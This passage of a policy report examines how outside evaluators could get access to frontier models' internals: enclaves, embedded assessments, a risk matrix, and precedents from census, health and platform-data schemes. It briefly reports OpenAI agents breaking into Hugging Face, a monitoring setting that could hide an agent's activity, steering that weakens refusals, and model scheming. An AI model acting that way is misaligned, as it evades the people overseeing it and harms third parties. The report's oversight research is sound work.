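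A size limit wouldn't stop someone from taking a short secret, such as a description of the architecture. The checkpoint could therefore also limit results to certain types, such as probe scores or averages over many prompts. But tighter limits make the enclave less useful for exploratory research, in which people often don't know in advance what they need to see.

Inside the enclave, Pour Demain's design would let evaluators read activations, steer the model, see which experts process each token and compute gradients with respect to the input. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar design, with a "standardised Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that returns measurements without revealing the weights. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but the interface still needs to be implemented and tested.

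### What the Pour Demain prototype showed

Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, the 744-billion-parameter model mentioned above, on eight H200 GPUs in Tinfoil's enclave system and used vLLM-Lens to read activations. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain also demonstrated the controls on who can do what.

GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model with a permissive license, as SemiAnalysis notes, so the prototype had no secret weights to protect. The prototype shows that existing tools can read a very large model's activations inside an enclave. It is still an assumption that a closed developer would trust the enclave and that the developer's own serving software would work with the tools.

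The published measurements cover only reading. vLLM-Lens can also steer, so steering may need little extra work, but McCann-Sayles and Verma do not report testing it. Gradients would need different software.

They measured how much the enclave's protection slowed the model:

| Software | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% |
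| Plain vLLM without CUDA graphs | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens without CUDA graphs | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% |

These times seem to come from another model, since McCann-Sayles and Verma list separate slowdowns for GLM-5.1: 6.7% for plain vLLM with CUDA graphs and 33.4% for vLLM-Lens. The pattern is the same. The GPUs compute at nearly full speed inside the enclave, but the hardware has to encrypt the traffic between them and the main processor. With CUDA graphs, the main processor sends one instruction per token. vLLM-Lens has to turn the graphs off to read activations, so the main processor sends hundreds of instructions per token.

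The headline overhead of 33–38% excludes the slowdown from turning the graphs off. In the table, reading activations inside the enclave takes almost five times as long as ordinary serving outside it. Most of that increase also occurs without the enclave. It may be smaller when the model handles many requests at once, as in the vLLM-Lens developers' benchmark. It seems avoidable, since IBM's vLLM Hook includes its reading steps in the recording.

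### A closed model in an enclave

Google has tested an enclave with a closed model, but the test did not include access to the model's internals. Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 GPU and gave it unused questions from AILuminate, a private safety benchmark. Staff at AVERI, the auditing organization, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and judged the answers.

The evaluators still had to trust Google, which owned the model and the cloud, and whose services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't rebuild every part of the software to check its hash. AVERI also knew it couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, and accepted the setup anyway. The trial shows that a developer will put a closed model in an enclave, but not yet in one that outsiders can fully check.

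No one appears to have reported reading a closed model's activations inside an enclave, which would combine the Google and Pour Demain trials. The largest frontier models would also need many connected machines, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away and warned that current chips might not withstand a determined attacker.

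Computation may be a smaller obstacle than legal and review work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, which used the old model GPT-2 and public biology questions. Once everything was in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours. Trask and colleagues say the main delay now comes from legal agreements and code review. Evaluators would have to repeat part of the review whenever a developer changed its serving code, which could delay their study of new models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

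### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work at the developer's offices and use its internal tools. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization GovAI, sets out a detailed design for such assessments. Charnock also led the work on the three access levels, and Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain co-wrote both papers.

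Under the GovAI design, evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They can test internal systems, question staff and read documents such as incident reports. If they are studying a model's alignment, they also get white-box access to checkpoints from the middle of training. They can ask for anything else they need, and the developer must give a specific reason for refusing.

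Charnock and colleagues argue that deep access is safer on site than over the internet, where a stolen password could let an attacker copy the weights or remove safety controls. On site, the developer can issue its own laptops, log what evaluators do and check material before it leaves the building. But evaluators on site may overhear or see things unrelated to their work, which a remote interface avoids.

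They want assessments to be continuous because internal systems change quickly. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavorable. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets similar conditions. Evaluators must be independent of the company, transparent about their methods and findings, and safe from retaliation. They must also have access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees. The letter asks each developer to host several evaluation organizations with different expertise, while Charnock and colleagues suggest using more than one where necessary.

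Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to examine training, including checkpoints, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. It argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Apollo plans to offer such assessments, so it stands to benefit from demand for them.

Company leaders have promised to host embedded evaluators, but the evidence so far comes from two short engagements. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation organization METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitors. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and their AI-assisted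 analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits.

These visits show that on-site evaluators can find problems no activation-reading service would reveal, such as the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. Neither investigation focused on model internals, so the visits do not show whether working on site gives outsiders better access to them. The developer also still controls the building, laptops and accounts, so evaluators depend on its cooperation unless a contract or law protects their access.

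### Does embedding replace a common interface?

An evaluator with the same tools as a senior employee may not need a special interface for outsiders. Internal tools may also work better, since the company built them for its own models and the people who maintain them work nearby. If embedding gave every serious evaluator this kind of access, developers could reasonably question the need to build a separate interface.

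But each company's tools will probably differ. Anthropic built Garçon for its own staff, and someone who learned to use it would still have to learn another system at OpenAI or Google. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to rotate between assessments, or to have colleagues from outside the company review their findings, so that they don't grow too close to the developer. They acknowledge that each new evaluator would have to learn that developer's systems. Since there are few qualified evaluators, relearning basic operations would use up scarce time.

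Using different tools at each company would also make their quarterly reports harder to compare. A common interface would let evaluators run the same measurement at both companies, then use each company's internal tools to investigate anything surprising.

Installing a common interface inside a company should be easier than opening one to the internet, because evaluators would be working under the company's security rules. The developer would still have to match the standard names to its model's parts. Some of the evaluators' work might not require a visit. Charnock and colleagues, citing Apollo, note that a developer can offer checkpoints through an API, as it does finished models. They also suggest that early pilots could use tests that evaluators write and developers run.

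Most researchers will not be embedded at an AI company. A graduate student with a new method for detecting deception, for example, is unlikely to get a position at OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says embedding should complement broader access for independent researchers. With a common interface, the student could develop the method on an open model through NDIF, and an embedded evaluator could later run the same code on a closed model.

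## What risks come with letting outsiders change activations?

Someone who can change a closed model's activations might misuse the model, damage it or learn how its developer built it. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, set up a taskforce to map risks like these. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), rates how much each kind of access to a closed model contributes to each kind of threat.

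The report draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and on individual consultations. The 39 experts included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI companies. Google, which supported the project, develops closed models and so has an interest in how outsiders describe these risks. Still, the report favors more outside evaluation and suggests that agreed safeguards would make developers more willing to allow it.

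### How reading and writing compare

Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven categories of risk and one outcome, weaponization. The table shows their ratings for three of the eight kinds of access in their Access–Risk Matrix. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Risk | What happens | Ordinary queries | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
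| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | – | – | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the model's safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive information | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | An attacker obtains an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
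| Access persistence | Access outlasts the agreed period and someone exploits it | Medium | – | High |
| Weaponization | Someone uses the model to cause real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |

"High" means that an attack would be much harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" means that it helps little or only indirectly.

Write access has four high ratings, more than any other access in the matrix. Hurel and colleagues consider it the most dangerous because it lets an attacker tamper with the model's behavior directly, whereas someone with read-only access has to find another way to use what they learn. Research on open models has found that changing activations can weaken refusals.

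Reading activations carries a greater risk of theft and accidental exposure than changing them, because those risks come from information getting out. Detailed outputs can reveal something about a model's parameters, even without access to activations. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, say it is unclear how much of a practical threat this is. They also list as an open question how much grey-box access would add to the risks of black-box access.

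The ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative". They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, an earlier matrix from the Institute for Security and Technology, also relied on working groups, interviews and a survey. A host could use either matrix as a checklist, but not to calculate the chance of an incident.

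Only some of the examples in the RUSI report involve evaluators or researchers. In one of these, Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A research interface would prevent this kind of leak because researchers would never have the weights.

### Does the danger end with the session?

Hurel and colleagues' ratings for reading and writing cover more than a research interface would need to allow, because both group activations with weights. The high rating for theft through reading refers to someone copying the model's weights or design, and an interface that returned only activations would rule out copying the weights. The ratings for writing cover both temporary changes to activations and permanent changes to weights and safety controls. Most of the threats listed under writing,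 such as backdoors and poisoned training, involve a permanent change.

Elsewhere, the report distinguishes a jailbreak, which leaves the model unchanged and whose effect ends with the session, from manipulation, which produces a different model and affects everyone who uses it afterward. By these definitions, an intervention on activations is closer to a jailbreak because it lasts for one run.

The ratings for manipulation and access persistence therefore seem too high for an interface that permits only temporary changes. This reasoning does not apply to the ratings for safety bypass and weaponization, because if an altered model writes out dangerous instructions, the user still has them after the session ends.

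The host also has to make sure the change is temporary. When several users share a batch, a mistake in the row boundaries could apply one person's steering vector to someone else's request. Serving programs may also save the keys and values from one request and reuse them for another that begins with the same text, so the host would have to keep those from altered runs separate. A researcher can save an intervention and apply it again the next day, as Ember's users could with their variants. The host can prevent this only by refusing the request.

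A narrower form of write access may carry less risk. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (2026) argues that customers should be able to give a model vectors as input, in addition to text, and that this creates no fundamentally new way to attack the model as long as customers see only its outputs. This argument rests on what an attacker can observe, so it is more reassuring about leaks than about misuse. It also does not cover services that return activations or let customers change them partway through a run.

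### Limits and the experiments they would block

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably control the risks of deeper access with technical measures and safeguards that other industries already use. But people in the field have not agreed on which safeguards are appropriate, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of a May 2026 event. Seven limits seem most relevant to a research interface, and each would also block some legitimate experiments.

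Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers vet evaluators and screen their staff. This would make it harder for an intruder to pose as a researcher, but it could also exclude a student with no institutional backing who wants to repeat a published steering experiment. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers, but a linguist studying how a model represents grammar does not fit neatly into any of these groups.

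Hurel and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving people only the access their task requires. An interface could apply it by offering separate tiers for reading and changing activations. With read access alone, a researcher could train a probe to detect evaluation awareness but could not suppress that awareness to see whether the model's behavior changes.

A host can let researchers change activations without letting them read any. Some researchers need to steer a model but only need to see its text, so a host worried mainly about leaks could give them write access and keep all activations private. Those researchers could not test whether the model had detected the steering but not mentioned it, since that requires reading the activations.

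A host could offer researchers a short list of operations, such as adding or replacing a vector at a chosen layer, instead of running their code. It could then check every request before running it, which is much harder with arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list custom attention mechanisms and changes to how gradients flow through a model among the things arbitrary code allows. With only a short list of operations, a researcher couldn't replace the attention formula in one layer to test a theory of how the model copies names. The host could add operations on request, but researchers often don't know which ones they need until they have tried several.

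A menu of approved operations protects the host's machines and secrets better than it prevents misuse, because an approved operation can still change how the model behaves. The host could limit the menu to features it has reviewed, but researchers could then no longer test concepts missing from the host's feature dictionary.

**Checks on outputs.** A filter could screen the altered model's text and withhold anything dangerous. But it would also remove the answers an evaluator needs to see when testing whether a model is hiding its knowledge of dangerous chemistry. Even AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels, includes the option to turn such filters off. The host could instead score the answers on its own machines and return only the score, but the evaluator would then have to trust the scoring.

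**Caps on exported data.** Hurel and colleagues suggest environments that export nothing, and contracts that forbid evaluators from collecting outputs to train a copy of the model. A less strict host might allow one gigabyte a day, which would be plenty for probe scores but too little for training a sparse autoencoder elsewhere. For a model as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking, recording one layer's activations for 50 million tokens produces about 717 gigabytes, which would take almost two years to export at that rate. The researcher could instead train the autoencoder on the host's machines if the host had computing power to spare.

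Session logs let a host investigate misuse and look for suspicious patterns. But they would also deter evaluators with private test questions from using the interface, because a developer that can read the questions can train its next model to answer them. Reuel and colleagues would like to see systems that reveal nothing about the model to the auditor or about the audit to the developer.

A secure enclave could provide some of this privacy. A developer could also allow only a "clean team" to read the logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a clean team as staff who see confidential information but are kept apart from competitive decisions. The evaluator would have to trust the developer to keep the team separate.

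Reviewers could also mistake ordinary research for theft. The thousands of nearly identical prompts in a study like that of Chlenski and colleagues might look like an attempt to copy the model to a reviewer who doesn't know their purpose.

Accounts that close automatically leave fewer forgotten logins for attackers to find. But a researcher whose account closes after three months can't repeat the experiment a year later to check a disputed result. Reuel and colleagues say that reproducing research on closed models depends on stable access to a version even after the developer has replaced it. Short access periods can also limit the original work. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less of access usually lack time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Renewable accounts would help if the host also kept the old model available.

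Expiry does not stop an attacker who acts quickly. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a security newsletter, unauthorized users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access Anthropic had given a contractor, on the same day the model's limited release began. Hurel and colleagues also recommend hardware security keys and monitoring for unusual activity, which are better suited to stopping someone with a stolen login.

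### How much risk would an interface add?

Anyone with the right hardware can already change the activations of an open-weight model, with no vetting, logging or time limit. An interface therefore adds misuse risk only if someone could do things with an altered closed model that they couldn't do with the best altered open one. The RUSI matrix does not measure this difference, because Hurel and colleagues considered only closed models. Yet their example of model manipulation is WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals built from an open model.

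The difference depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at around four to eight months, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. If this also held for the most dangerous abilities, an interface to a year-old closed model would add little risk of misuse, and the host could open it to many researchers with light restrictions. But closed models could be much further ahead in some abilities, such as hacking, than in others, such as writing.

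The argument is weakest for a model that its developer has just finished, because for several months an interface might give outsiders abilities that no open model offers. Safety evaluators also need access most during this period, when their findings could still affect the release. For these models, it makes more sense to give a small, carefully vetted group broad write access than to give a large group a set of operations too limited for serious tests. The host could relax the vetting as open models came to offer the same abilities.

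Open models also do not make a developer's secrets less valuable. Researchers can learn a great deal from the internals of a Llama model without learning how OpenAI designed its own models, so limits on reading and exporting data might have to stay after limits on changing activations are relaxed.

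## What do researcher-access schemes in other fields show?

Statistics offices have vetted outside researchers and checked their results for decades, and health services and social media companies have more recently tried their own schemes. Their experience helps in judging how a host might control access to a model's internals. The comparison is limited because these schemes give access to records. Unlike a record, a model can change when researchers study it, and it can write instructions for a weapon.

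### Research data centers and the Five Safes

The U.S. Census Bureau opened its first research data center in Boston in 1994 and now runs more than 30 with partner institutions, mostly universities. These are secure rooms where outside researchers analyze confidential census, tax and business records. The Bureau reviews each proposal and asks, among other things, whether the project needs confidential data and will benefit the Bureau's work. Approved researchers pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of secrecy, and breaking it can mean up to five years in prison. They work on the Bureau's computers, and staff check all results before they leave the center. Host institutions pay much of the running cost.

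Economists have used these records to follow individual firms over many years. One well-known study found that small firms do not grow systematically faster than large ones of the same age. The main complaint about the centers is that approval can take many months.

In the early 2000s, Felix Ritchie and colleagues at the UK's Office for National Statistics organized this kind of practice into a framework now called the Five Safes. Its five questions also make sense for a model, although the right-hand column here is an analogy that no statistics office has tested:

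| Part | Question about records | Question about a model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Is this a proper use of the model, even if the results embarrass its developer? |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Will they also avoid misusing an altered model? |
| Safe settings | Can anyone copy the records? | Can anyone copy the weights? |
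| Safe data | How much detail does the project need? | Which layers and how many tokens does it need? |
| Safe outputs | Could a result identify a person? | Could a result reveal how the developer built the model, or help someone cause harm? |

The answers to the framework's five questions depend on one another. A statistics office can show detailed records to vetted people in a locked room, while a file that anyone can download must contain much less detail. But the framework has no question about what a researcher may change, because an analyst who edits a census file edits only a working copy. A host that offered write access to a model would need to add one.

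Checking results one at a time can also miss what they reveal together. Census Bureau researchers reconstructed individual records from the Bureau's published 2010 census tables, matched them with commercial data and correctly identified about 52 million people, or one in six residents. These tables were ordinary publications, not outputs from a research data center, but the same risk applies to any host that releases many small results from one source.

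### One query for two competing vendors

OpenSAFELY is the closest technical match to a common model interface. It lets researchers analyze the family-doctor records of 58 million patients in England, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). Two competing software companies, TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), hold the records in separate data centers. The Bennett Institute, part of the University of Oxford, leads development of the software that runs in both.

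Accounts by the Bennett Institute (2025) and OpenSAFELY describe the workflow:

1. The researcher writes code in ehrQL, a query language for health records, to define the dataset.
2. The researcher writes the statistical analysis in Python, R or Stata and tests everything on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but random contents.
3. The researcher puts the code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and submits it. A public log shows who requested each job, when, and what it does.
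4. OpenSAFELY's tools run the code inside the data centers. The researcher never sees a patient's record.
5. The researcher views summary tables, graphs and error logs in a secure viewer called Airlock, which restricts very large files and certain file types.
6. To take a result out, the researcher explains what each file shows. Two trained checkers each mark it approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. Most requests take less than a week.
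7. Approved files leave the secure environment.

Researchers using OpenSAFELY write a data query once, and its tools automatically translate it for each company's machines and databases (Bennett Institute, 2025). *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic* used this method on the records of 57 million patients. The team ran the same code separately at both companies, had the summary results checked, and then combined them.

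The query language also limits what researchers can extract. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) explains that a dataset can have only one row per patient. If a patient has three prescriptions for atorvastatin, the researcher can't extract them as a list. The row might instead give the first date, the last date and the count. Researchers therefore have to decide what they need before they extract anything.

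Vetting now has two stages, first the user and then the project. According to minutes published by OpenSAFELY (2026), two advisory groups, one from the medical profession and one on data, review each project application. NHS England, the public body that controls the data, makes the final decision. It also funds the service, and the Wellcome Trust, a charitable foundation, has given long-term grants. Project teams now pay a fee too, which OpenSAFELY describes as an annual charge and Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences lists as £25,000 per project.

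By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organizations had used OpenSAFELY for more than 200 projects and published over 100 outputs (OpenSAFELY, 2026). The project total was 181 in late 2024, so growth since then has been slow. These figures don't show how many individuals used the platform.

Contracts are part of the reason. In July 2024, OpenSAFELY (2024) told users that the service was temporarily closed because NHS England had not completed commercial agreements with the two companies. Both had supplied computing infrastructure free of charge, and the agreements would now cover their costs. The TPP half of the service was due to restart first, and in January 2026 researchers still had no access to the Optum half.

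By then NHS England had decided to pay Optum £2.27 million, including tax, to redevelop its part of the service over up to 12 months. NHS England's contract notice, *EMIS OpenSAFELY Redevelopment* (2025), justifies the lack of competition by stating that no other supplier could do the work. The records are in Optum's data center, so NHS England could not hire anyone else to install the software there.

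The 2024 closure also involved a gap in the information shared between the two hosts, TPP and EMIS. Patients can opt out of having their records used for research, but if a patient moved from a TPP practice to an EMIS practice and then opted out, TPP had no way of knowing. OpenSAFELY's interim solution was to remove every patient who had moved between the two. Similarly, a researcher whom one AI developer had banned for misuse could keep working on another developer's model unless the two shared that information.

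### Social Science One

Facebook's main scheme for outside researchers was voluntary. It began in April 2018, weeks after news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up an organization called Social Science One to mediate between the company and researchers. Facebook promised researchers data on the links people shared, to study elections and democracy, and agreed that they could publish without its approval.

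The design dealt carefully with conflicts of interest. A committee of senior academics would see confidential company information and choose the research topics, but could not publish research based on it. Other academics would apply for the data. The Social Science Research Council, a U.S. nonprofit, organized the peer review, and charitable foundations funded the grants so that researchers would not depend on Facebook's money.

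But only Facebook could deliver the data. King and Persily had expected the work to take about two months, and it took twenty. Privacy concerns caused much of the delay. Facebook's engineers eventually added random noise to the figures so that nobody could learn whether a particular person had clicked a link, which also made the figures less precise. In 2019, with the main dataset still unreleased, the foundations threatened to withdraw. Facebook released the dataset in February 2020, with information on 38 million links, and researchers used it to study which news stories people saw and shared.

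In September 2021, Facebook told researchers that part of the data was wrong. The U.S. figures covered only about half of the users they were supposed to include, because they omitted people whose political leanings Facebook could not detect. Those people probably read different things from other users, so omitting them could have distorted findings about U.S. users as a whole. The problem, which Facebook called a technical error, had gone unnoticed for about 19 months until Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with a separate report that Facebook had just published.

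### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access through two routes.

Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, such as posts on X. Researchers apply to the company, which decides whether they qualify. Article 40(4) covers internal data, and regulators vet the researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) lists the main conditions. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data, and they may request only the data they need to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health.

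Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in a company's home country, which for most of these companies is Ireland, decides whether researchers get access to internal data. A delegated act, a set of detailed rules under the main law, specifies the procedure. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) says the act also covers data formats and documentation. The rules took effect on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025).

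*Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains how researchers request data from companies. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, which makes a preliminary assessment and forwards the application to the Irish regulator. The regulator then assesses it in full and, if it approves, sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. The company can ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. The regulator monitors the researchers after they receive the data and can end their access.

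Vetted access has little track record so far. When Matheson wrote, some time after February 2026, the Irish regulator had not yet sent any company a request and had reportedly rejected one application. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews. If so, AlgorithmWatch would be among the first to use it.

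Access to public data has a longer and worse record, at least at X. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three violations of the DSA, including obstructing researchers. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that X accepted 4.7% of the data requests it received. X had rejected applicants who could not prove that the data would serve only research on systemic risks. According to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the Commission replied that researchers need not prove that the data could serve only one purpose. It also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay.

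Researchers can also sue for access. On February 17, 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data before the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case about the German elections because it waited too long to go to court.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to make access free and process applications faster. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, was cautious about whether this would last. He cited a tracker where researchers submit their correspondence with platforms. None of the applicants to X recorded there had received direct access. The tracker covers only people who chose to report and does not yet show how X behaves under the new plan.

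On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), giving OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is separate from the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the DSA has no category for AI services, so ChatGPT qualifies because it can search the web. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

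Vermeulen and Lemoine think the law could let people examine ChatGPT's inner workings, including how it chooses and ranks its sources. A vetted researcher might therefore request records of which websites it cites. It is much less clear that anyone could demand a research interface, because Article 40 gives a right to data, and the activations from a new steering experiment do not exist until someone runs it. A company can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would seriously endanger its trade secrets or security, and OpenAI would probably do so if someone asked for activations.

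### What carries over to a model

The best-supported lesson is that access depends on the host's continued cooperation, even when the technology works. OpenSAFELY had working software in both data centers and still lost one of them because it had no contract. Social Science One had money, researchers and a peer-review process, but no dataset for almost two years. An AI developer would be in the same position as Optum or Facebook, because nobody else can install an interface on its servers. Researchers would be safer if an agreement fixed the cost and period of access before they began their studies.

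Researchers also need an independent way to check what the host gives them. Facebook's mistake came to light only because the company had published other figures on the same subject. Comparing a model's answers on the research service and the public one might show that the host had connected the interface to the wrong version. The comparison would miss an interface that returned activations from the wrong layer, because the answers would still match.

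X's record is evidence against letting a company decide which outsiders may study it. Under OpenSAFELY, NHS England makes that decision, and the two software companies have no obvious stake in whether a study of a drug turns out well. An AI developer does have a direct stake in a study of whether its model deceives people. But X may be unusually hostile, and no one has compared similar platforms with and without outside vetting.

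OpenSAFELY also shows that competing companies can run the same research code without giving up their data. This is only indirect evidence that AI developers could do the same. The two English companies record similar things, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, for a single health service, and NHS England can set terms for both. OpenAI and Anthropic have no common customer of this kind, and their models' internals may differ more than the two companies' medical records do.

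Output checking transfers badly to model internals. A trained checker can see that a table cell describes only two patients, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a file of activations reveals a trade secret. OpenSAFELY restricts some machine-learning methods, partly because no one has worked out how to check their outputs safely. Interpretability researchers often want to export this kind of output, such as a trained probe or a sparse autoencoder. Probe scores and averages would be easier to check, although a host would still have to consider what many of them reveal together.

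The pace of work also differs. If a researcher needed 20 rounds of steering and each took a week to check, the checks alone would take 20 weeks. OpenSAFELY reduces this problem by letting researchers see summary results in Airlock and request checks only for what they want to export. A model host could offer a similar workspace, but the researcher would still see the steered model's text there and could remember a dangerous instruction without exporting a file. Checking only what leaves the workspace would therefore prevent this kind of misuse less well than it protects patients' privacy.

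NNsight's fake values are a fairly close equivalent of dummy data, but they can't show which layer is worth studying. The Bennett Institute sees an advantage in dummy data discouraging researchers from changing their analysis halfway through, because such changes can bias results. Exploratory work on a model's internals depends on such changes, so researchers would have to explore an open model before running a fixed test on the closed one.

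Public logs like OpenSAFELY's would help outsiders see whom an AI developer had admitted and what they had studied. Safety evaluators could not accept immediate publication of their code if it contained private test questions. OpenSAFELY lets researchers keep code private during development but requires them to publish it with their results, or within 12 months of first running it on real records if they abandon the project. An AI host could disclose each job immediately and publish its code later, except for any test questions still in use.

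## How have interfaces become standard in the AI industry?

Many programs send text to language models in a format that OpenAI published in 2023 for its own customers. Competitors copied the format without any committee choosing it as a standard. Two other interfaces, one for connecting models to tools and one for naming and loading open models, spread in a similar way. Access to token probabilities, by contrast, has become less standard. OpenAI used to return them on request but doesn't for its newest models.

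### The chat-completions format

OpenAI's first commercial interface took text and returned a continuation. After releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI built a replacement called chat completions, which it says took a weekend. A request contains a model name and a list of messages, each with a role and some text. The roles separate the developer's instructions from what the user and the model have written. The reply contains a list of "choices", and the customer's program reads the model's text from the first one.

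A rival can accept these requests without changing its model. Its server arranges the messages into the prompt layout the model expects, runs the model, and returns the text under OpenAI's field names. The format does not depend on how many layers the model has or what hardware it runs on. Developers of software for running open models also copied the format. The documentation of tidyverse, a collection of packages for the programming language R, describes a single function that can connect to vLLM, various cloud providers, and Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer.

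Copying the format of OpenAI's interface made it easier for rivals to attract OpenAI's customers. According to Google's *OpenAI compatibility*, a developer can move a program to Gemini by changing three lines, which in Google's example contain the access key, the server's address and the model's name. Google recommends its own interface to people who aren't already using OpenAI's software, so it presumably copied the format mainly to attract those who are.

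Standard interfaces made it easier for customers to change providers. When OpenAI introduced a newer format, one developer wrote in the forum thread *Introducing the Responses API* that he was reluctant to adopt it because the old format would let him move to Meta's Llama 4 with far less trouble.

OpenAI also gained, though less obviously, because developers wrote thousands of apps for a format it controlled and its competitors had to follow its design. However, competitors' copying of the format also made it easier for developers to leave OpenAI. Fast Company Middle East describes the format as an informal industry standard.

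That control matters when the format changes. In March 2025, OpenAI launched the Responses API, which handles tools and long tasks better than the older chat-completions format. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's promise at the time to support chat completions "indefinitely". OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* still lists the old format as supported but recommends the new one for all new projects. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 models accepted chat-completions requests only if they did not involve tool calls, in which a model has the customer's program do something such as search a database. OpenAI has kept its promise, but developers who want GPT-6.2 to use tools have to switch to the Responses API.

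Others are now standardizing OpenAI's newer format, the Responses API. Open Responses, launched on January 15, 2026, is a "vendor-neutral" specification based on that API, with a charter and tests that any provider can run on its own service. InfoQ (2026) reports that it has early adopters and lets providers decide how much of a model's reasoning to disclose.

*Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026) points out that services compatible with OpenAI's widely copied format still differ in their capabilities and limits, and that developers have to handle these differences themselves. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the IETF, which sets many internet standards, and it has no official standing.

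### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools and data. The owner of a database, for example, writes a small program called an MCP server, which lists the operations it offers. Any application that supports MCP can read the list and request an operation.

A common protocol is attractive because it reduces the number of integrations developers have to write. Suppose 10 applications each need to work with 50 tools. If every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write 500 connectors. With a common protocol, they add support once to each application and each tool, which takes 60 implementations.

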